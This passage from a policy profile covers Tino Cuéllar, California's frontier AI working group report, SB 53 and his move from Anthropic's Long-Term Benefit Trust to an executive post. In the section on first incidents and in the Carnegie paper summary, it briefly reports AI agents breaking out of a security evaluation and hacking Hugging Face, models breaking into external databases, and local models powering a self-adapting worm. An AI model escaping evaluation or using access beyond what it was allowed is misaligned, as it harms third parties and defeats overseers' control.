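The California report said that inaction would be extremely harmful if those who predict the most extreme risks are right, but that the group was uncertain whether they were. The proposed remedies did not become much stronger as the evidence did. The Venice statement had called for mandatory safety cases, while the California report mentions them only as something developers should be open about.

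The group took no position on any particular bill and did not propose licences, approval before release or a new liability rule. Legal scholars had raised liability and insurance at the start of *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report* (Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, 2025). The final report mentions insurance as one way to make companies bear the costs they impose on others, and notes that independently verified safety practices might reduce a company's exposure to lawsuits.

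### From the report to SB 53

Within weeks, in July 2025, Wiener announced amendments to another of his bills, SB 53, that took up the recommendations. He credited the working group in the announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Anthropic, which Cuéllar later joined, endorsed the bill. The Senate gave final approval by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after his veto.

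The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) follows the working group's five recommendations unevenly:

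| Recommendation | What SB 53 requires | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Large developers publish a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments; smaller frontier developers publish basic facts about each new model | How developers acquire data and how people use the models |
| Whistleblower protection | No retaliation against employees who work on critical safety risks; an anonymous internal channel at large developers | Contractors, and special protection for other staff |
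| Third-party evaluation | Large developers describe how they use outside evaluators | Any duty to use them, and the safe harbour |
| Adverse event reporting | Developers report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Most near misses, and models below the compute threshold |
| Thresholds | More than 10^26 operations of training compute; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Any test of a model's danger or reach |

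Large developers must also follow the safety frameworks they publish, so an employee who reports that a company ignored its own framework is reporting a breach of the law. This closes the gap the working group identified, at least for employees the law covers. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for even the smallest company in this group. The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller frontier developers.

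Of the report's recommendations, SB 53 weakened the one on outside testing the most. One of the report's key principles lists whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as tools for transparency. The legislature copied that sentence into its findings almost word for word, but dropped the third-party evaluations. As a result, SB 53 relies much more on trust than on verification. It prohibits developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but gives no agency the right to test a model to check those statements.

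The thresholds are also odd, because Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly for selecting models by cost and computing power, and then signed a law that selects them by computing power and revenue. The working group's influence is clearer in the procedure for updating the thresholds. From 2027, the state's technology department must recommend changes each year and take into account three considerations that the report also lists: how early a developer can know that it is covered, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it.

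*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell 2025) reported that SB 53 had grown weaker after industry lobbying and had lost safety and liability provisions. A later article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell 2025), criticised late amendments that narrowed which employees the law protects. Other staff can still report violations of SB 53 under California's general whistleblower law. But that law covers illegal acts, so it is less help to an engineer outside the safety team who sees a danger that breaks no rule.

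### The first incidents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a security evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California officials said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Wiener said Newsom should have accepted the original bill.

The officials' reading is understandable given the law's wording. Most of the incidents the law lists involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to provoke it.

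The working group shares some responsibility for this, since it had recommended a narrow list. But it had also suggested letting the agency widen the list, and the legislature didn't give the agency that power. The technology department's yearly review covers only the definitions of frontier models and their developers, so nobody has the job of reconsidering what counts as an incident.

Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, note that after the hack, developers quickly found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. They were more worried by a University of Toronto experiment showing that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm that adapts as it spreads. SB 53 encourages but does not require reports about models below the frontier. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*,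 points to another weakness in state laws, which require developers to report an incident but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence they must keep.

California has since moved back towards parts of SB 1047. According to Moses, one new law creates a voluntary class of state-approved auditors and another will require AI auditors to register from 2029, but neither requires developers to hire one. In September 2026 Newsom ordered agencies to prepare recommendations on mandatory independent verification, kill switches and wider incident reporting. Johnson found in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls of mandatory audits. CBS News reported in *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and a state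 senator have gone further and introduced a bill to slow AI development with "speed limits".

Cuéllar is one of 13 authors of *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie report on putting SB 53 into practice. It came out in November, after he had joined Anthropic, although he did his share of the work at Carnegie. He and his coauthors defended the law as a "critical first step" that should not be the last. They wanted California to strengthen outside evaluation, make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. They also wrote that previously hypothetical risks were now documented, such as models breaking into external databases.

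### Is it enough, and is it too much?

Critics who think disclosure is too weak can point to the Hugging Face case. The working group anticipated part of their objection, writing that transparency alone guarantees neither accountability nor compensation for victims. It argued that companies could become more open at little cost, and that public comparison would push them into a "race to the top" on safety. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. But such competition works only if outsiders can tell a safe company from one that writes good reports, and SB 53 omitted the recommendations that would have helped them most.

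A second criticism is that a demand for evidence favours inaction. Tobacco companies, for example, called for more research in order to delay regulation. The working group answered that forecasts count as evidence, and that disclosure and incident reports produce the evidence that later laws will need. It cited a British government review which put the cost of ignoring climate change at 5 per cent or more of GDP a year, and the cost of acting at about 1 per cent. This is a good answer to anyone who would wait for a disaster, but the group never said what finding would justify stricter rules. Without such a standard, each new warning can become a reason to gather more evidence. The final report added alarming findings but kept broadly the same remedies.

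Companies, by contrast, complain that state rules are a burden and that 50 sets of them would be worse. The group replied that developers already produce much of this information for their own use, and that incident reporting adds no burden until an incident occurs. SB 53 also blocks new local rules on the same subject and exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from most of its requirements. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which limits the differences between states but does not remove them.

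The federal government may settle the matter first. Moses writes that a Justice Department task force on AI litigation is targeting California's laws, among others. It could challenge them on free speech grounds. The working group warned that courts are more likely to uphold compulsory disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial", and a company's assessment of its own catastrophic risk may not meet that standard.

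Congress could also override the state. For incident reports, SB 53 lets developers follow a federal standard instead if it is at least roughly as strict as California's. But no part of the law applies where federal law pre-empts it, even if the federal rule is weaker. The working group had wanted to leave room for federal action that gave people comparable protection, having seen weaker federal rules undercut states' attempts to regulate tobacco.

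## What has he done at Anthropic, and what does it mean for his independence?

Cuéllar began 2026 as president of the Carnegie Endowment. On 15 January LawZero (2026) named him to its board. Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero in Montreal to develop AI that is safe by design, as a global public good. On 21 January Cuéllar joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body independent of the company's management and investors that selects members of its board. He left Carnegie on 1 July. On 4 August Anthropic named him its first chief global affairs officer, in charge of its relations with governments, and he resigned from the Trust to take the job.

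When Cuéllar joined the Trust, Anthropic (2026) said he would return to Stanford in July to run the Knight-Hennessy scholarships and the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences. Anthropic's August announcement includes directing the center among his past posts, so he probably started that job and left within weeks. He is still a Stanford law professor, but Stanford Law School lists him as on leave.

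It is unclear whether he still sits on LawZero's board. LawZero's *Rt. Hon. Dame Jacinda Ardern, Former Prime Minister of New Zealand* (2026) listed him as a board member in March, after he had joined the Trust. Stanford's profile also lists him on the board, but it is at least partly out of date because it still calls him an Anthropic trustee. The question has mattered more since September, when Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to LawZero (2026). If Cuéllar has kept the seat, he helps direct an organisation that depends on money from two governments while he represents a commercial AI developer to them.

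### How the Trust works

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh a public mission as well as profit. The law gives them a lot of freedom in balancing the two, so it matters who picks them. Shareholders elect the directors of an ordinary company, but at Anthropic the Trust holds a special class of stock that has no economic value and lets it elect a growing share of the seven-member board, eventually a majority, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Trustees also advise the company's leaders on major decisions, especially about AI's risks.

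Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees who have no financial stake in the company and who choose new trustees in consultation with it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the trust is a "purpose trust" under Delaware law. Most trusts benefit particular people, but these trustees must serve a stated purpose, which mirrors the company's own.

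*Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong writer loops (2026), found that the Trust could elect four of the seven directors by October 2026, but one of those four seats was vacant. The Trust's three directors could not outvote the other three because the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties on the board. The other three included Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president.

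It is also unclear whether the Trust could survive a serious fight with Anthropic's stockholders. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 post from the blog AI Lab Watch, objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. The trust agreement is still not public.

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public has answered part of this objection, but not in a way that would reassure the critics. The company filed its prospectus on 26 October. Lichtenberg (2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*) counted five classes of common stock, only one of which the public can buy. According to Popular AI (2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*), the seven co-founders would hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder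 matters through a single special share. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*) concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust. He expects the Trust to run the company once enough founders leave, but called it "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

Cuéllar fits that description. Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the Trust, welcomed his background in law, governance and international affairs at a time when AI was changing the balance of power between countries. Cuéllar served on the Trust for six and a half months, during which the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic and the company confidentially filed a draft of its prospectus. The Trust does not have to make public filings, and there seems to be no public record of what Cuéllar advised or how he voted.

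### From trustee to executive

Cuéllar is now an Anthropic executive, and the Trust he once served on helps decide who supervises the company's executives. He reports to Daniela Amodei and works from the San Francisco headquarters, according to Dastin (2026), in *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy*. He leads the company's policy work, international strategy and relationships with governments. He had to put the Trust's purpose first when he was a trustee, but he now speaks for a company with a commercial interest in who may buy its models and which rules it must follow.

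His most difficult relationship is with the US government. The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy* reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after the company refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic sued. In June the Trump administration put export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, then lifted them about three weeks later, once the company agreed to security commitments. Cuéllar, who worked in Obama's White House, has to find common ground with this administration.

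The lawsuit also creates a small conflict of interest for Cuéllar's wife, Lucy Koh. According to the Daily Journal's *Former Justice Cuellar joins Anthropic as global affairs chief* (2026), the case is before a federal judge in San Francisco, and Koh sits on the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for that region. Federal law disqualifies a judge whose spouse is an officer of a company that is a party to the case, so she would almost certainly have to step aside from any appeal.

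Cuéllar made a short statement on each appointment. In January he praised the Trust as a way to keep decisions about AI "grounded in the broader public interest", and said Anthropic's leaders were genuinely committed to thinking about the effects of their work. In August he said that today's choices would determine whether AI advances science and improves lives or brings "enormous risk and growing inequality". He also said that "Democracies must set the terms on which this technology advances" and that there was "no more consequential place" to do this work than Anthropic. He didn't name a policy or describe a particular catastrophe in either statement. Both appeared in company announcements, so they are weak evidence of what he would say speaking only for himself.

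He has said little in public since. Anthropic declined to make him available to Reuters for an interview in August, and he does not appear to have given a major speech or testimony on AI as an Anthropic executive by early December. The November paper on SB 53 reflects his earlier work at Carnegie. Pho (2026), in *Who is Tino Cuéllar*, profiled him as the company's "global face", but other people have often represented it on big occasions:

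- In September, Dario Amodei was due to brief the UN Security Council, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dario Amodei and Sam Altman to brief UN Security Council on AI*.
- In October, co-founder Ben Mann signed an agreement on AI safety with Singapore, as Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU*, reported. The minister who witnessed it was Josephine Teo, who had been on Cuéllar's panel in New Delhi.
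- At the end of November, Amodei set out a new round of policy suggestions, which Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*, covered.

This leaves outsiders with almost nothing to judge Cuéllar by. He may still be busy, since much of a job like his consists of private meetings.

### Anthropic's framework and the California report

Anthropic wants stricter rules than Cuéllar's working group recommended in California. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* presents its Advanced AI Framework, which came out in June 2026, while he was still a trustee. The company had endorsed SB 53 the year before, but now argued that AI was advancing so fast that transparency alone was "no longer sufficient".

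| | California working group, 2025 | Anthropic's framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Power to stop a release | None proposed | Government could block or deter deployments that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm |
| Outside evaluation | Safe harbour for independent researchers | Developers must also engage a qualified evaluator, who publishes a review |
| Threshold | Training compute as a first filter only, with danger or reach as better measures in future | More than 10^25 operations of training compute, and either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending |

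The framework covers biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and the automation of AI research, which could make the other three risks worse. Its compute threshold is a tenth of SB 53's, and its research-spending test would cover a company that builds powerful models before it has much to sell. Fines would rise with repeated violations and depend on a company's global revenue, whereas SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation.

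The framework goes further than the working group on outside evaluation by making it mandatory. Anthropic also shares the group's worry about weak federal rules, and opposes any federal law that would override state laws unless it is at least as strong as the framework. The framework's main departure from the group's approach is the power to block a release. Disclosure lets the public, the courts and competitors put pressure on a developer, but it cannot stop one that is willing to take a risk openly.

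A blocking power also raises the problems of administrative law that Cuéllar spent years studying. An agency would have to justify its decision with evidence about a harm that had not happened yet, and a court could strike it down as arbitrary. Anthropic says the law should include safeguards against misuse of the power and could start with a lighter approach.

Cuéllar has not publicly endorsed the framework's blocking power, and nothing public shows that he helped write the framework, so it would be wrong to treat it as his own view. Trustees advise on decisions about AI's risks, so he may have discussed it before publication, but that is a guess. The documents he signed earlier also leave his view unclear, because the Venice statement allowed for outside approval before deployment, which is at least as strict as the blocking power, and the California report did not.

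The company's conduct is also harder to interpret than its proposal. According to Constantin, the European Union's AI Office has struggled to get access to frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought control over what outside reviewers may publish. Companies can have good reasons to withhold some findings, such as instructions for a cyberattack. But an evaluator who needs the company's permission to publish is much less independent than the one described in the framework.

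### The case for and against

Critics have written more about the Trust and Anthropic's share structure than about Cuéllar himself, so the argument that his move compromised him is largely an inference, though not a far-fetched one. He wrote a proposal with Dario Amodei in 2023, helped write the report behind a law that Anthropic endorsed, joined the Trust that oversees the company, and then took a job there. Stanford's profile also lists him as a board member of Inflection AI, which was co-founded by Suleyman, another coauthor of the 2023 proposal. A sceptic could reasonably say that he has been too close to the AI industry to be a neutral judge of how to regulate it.

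There is no evidence that the prospect of a job influenced the California report, which came out seven months before he joined the Trust and more than a year before Anthropic hired him. His move from trustee to executive is more troubling. An overseer who hopes to work for a company has a reason to avoid upsetting its leaders, and banning trustees from holding financial stakes does little to remove that reason if they can leave for a salaried post. Federal officials negotiating for a job must stay out of matters that affect the prospective employer. The Trust may have a similar rule, but its agreement is not public, and neither is the date when Cuéllar and Anthropic began discussing the job.

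Earlier trustees had also faced questions about divided loyalties. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* reports that Jason Matheny, then head of the research organisation RAND, left the Trust over a possible appearance of conflict of interest. Cuéllar led Carnegie, a similar institution, for more than five months while he was a trustee. Carnegie's institutional neutrality reduces the problem, but its scholars were writing about rules that would bind Anthropic.

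His departure also weakened the Trust. It left three trustees until Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined in October. Kahn reported then that Cuéllar's old seat was still empty as the company prepared to go public. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) predicts that pressure for profits after the company goes public will test its commitment to its mission.

Several people who know Cuéllar have defended him. Tani Cantil-Sakauye, who was chief justice while he was on the California Supreme Court, called him "a problem solver and a peace maker". Oren Cass, who founded the conservative think tank American Compass, told Reuters that Cuéllar would be open-minded towards the Trump administration and encourage good policymaking. Daniela Amodei praised his "deep commitment to the common good". Cass is a friend and Amodei is his boss. More importantly, all three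 were describing his character, and a conflict of interest can affect even an honest person.

A better defence is that he gave up the oversight role when he took the job, so he is not supervising his own employer. He also has a ten-year public record, which makes it easier to notice if his positions start to follow the company's interests. And an executive in charge of policy may be able to do more about how an AI company treats governments than a professor or a trustee can. Cuéllar's August remark about the most consequential place to work suggests that he sees it this way. But outsiders usually can't see the influence an executive has inside a company. If he talks Anthropic out of a bad position, the public may never hear of it, and if he fails, his job may require him to defend that position.

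Such a conflict could arise over automated AI research. The Carnegie paper he co-wrote recommends that California prepare for it, and Anthropic's own framework treats it as a danger. Yet Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus as saying that this automation is the core of the business plan and that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. He also thinks the prospectus plays down the danger of AI considerably. Governments that want to slow this work would probably raise the matter with Cuéllar's department.
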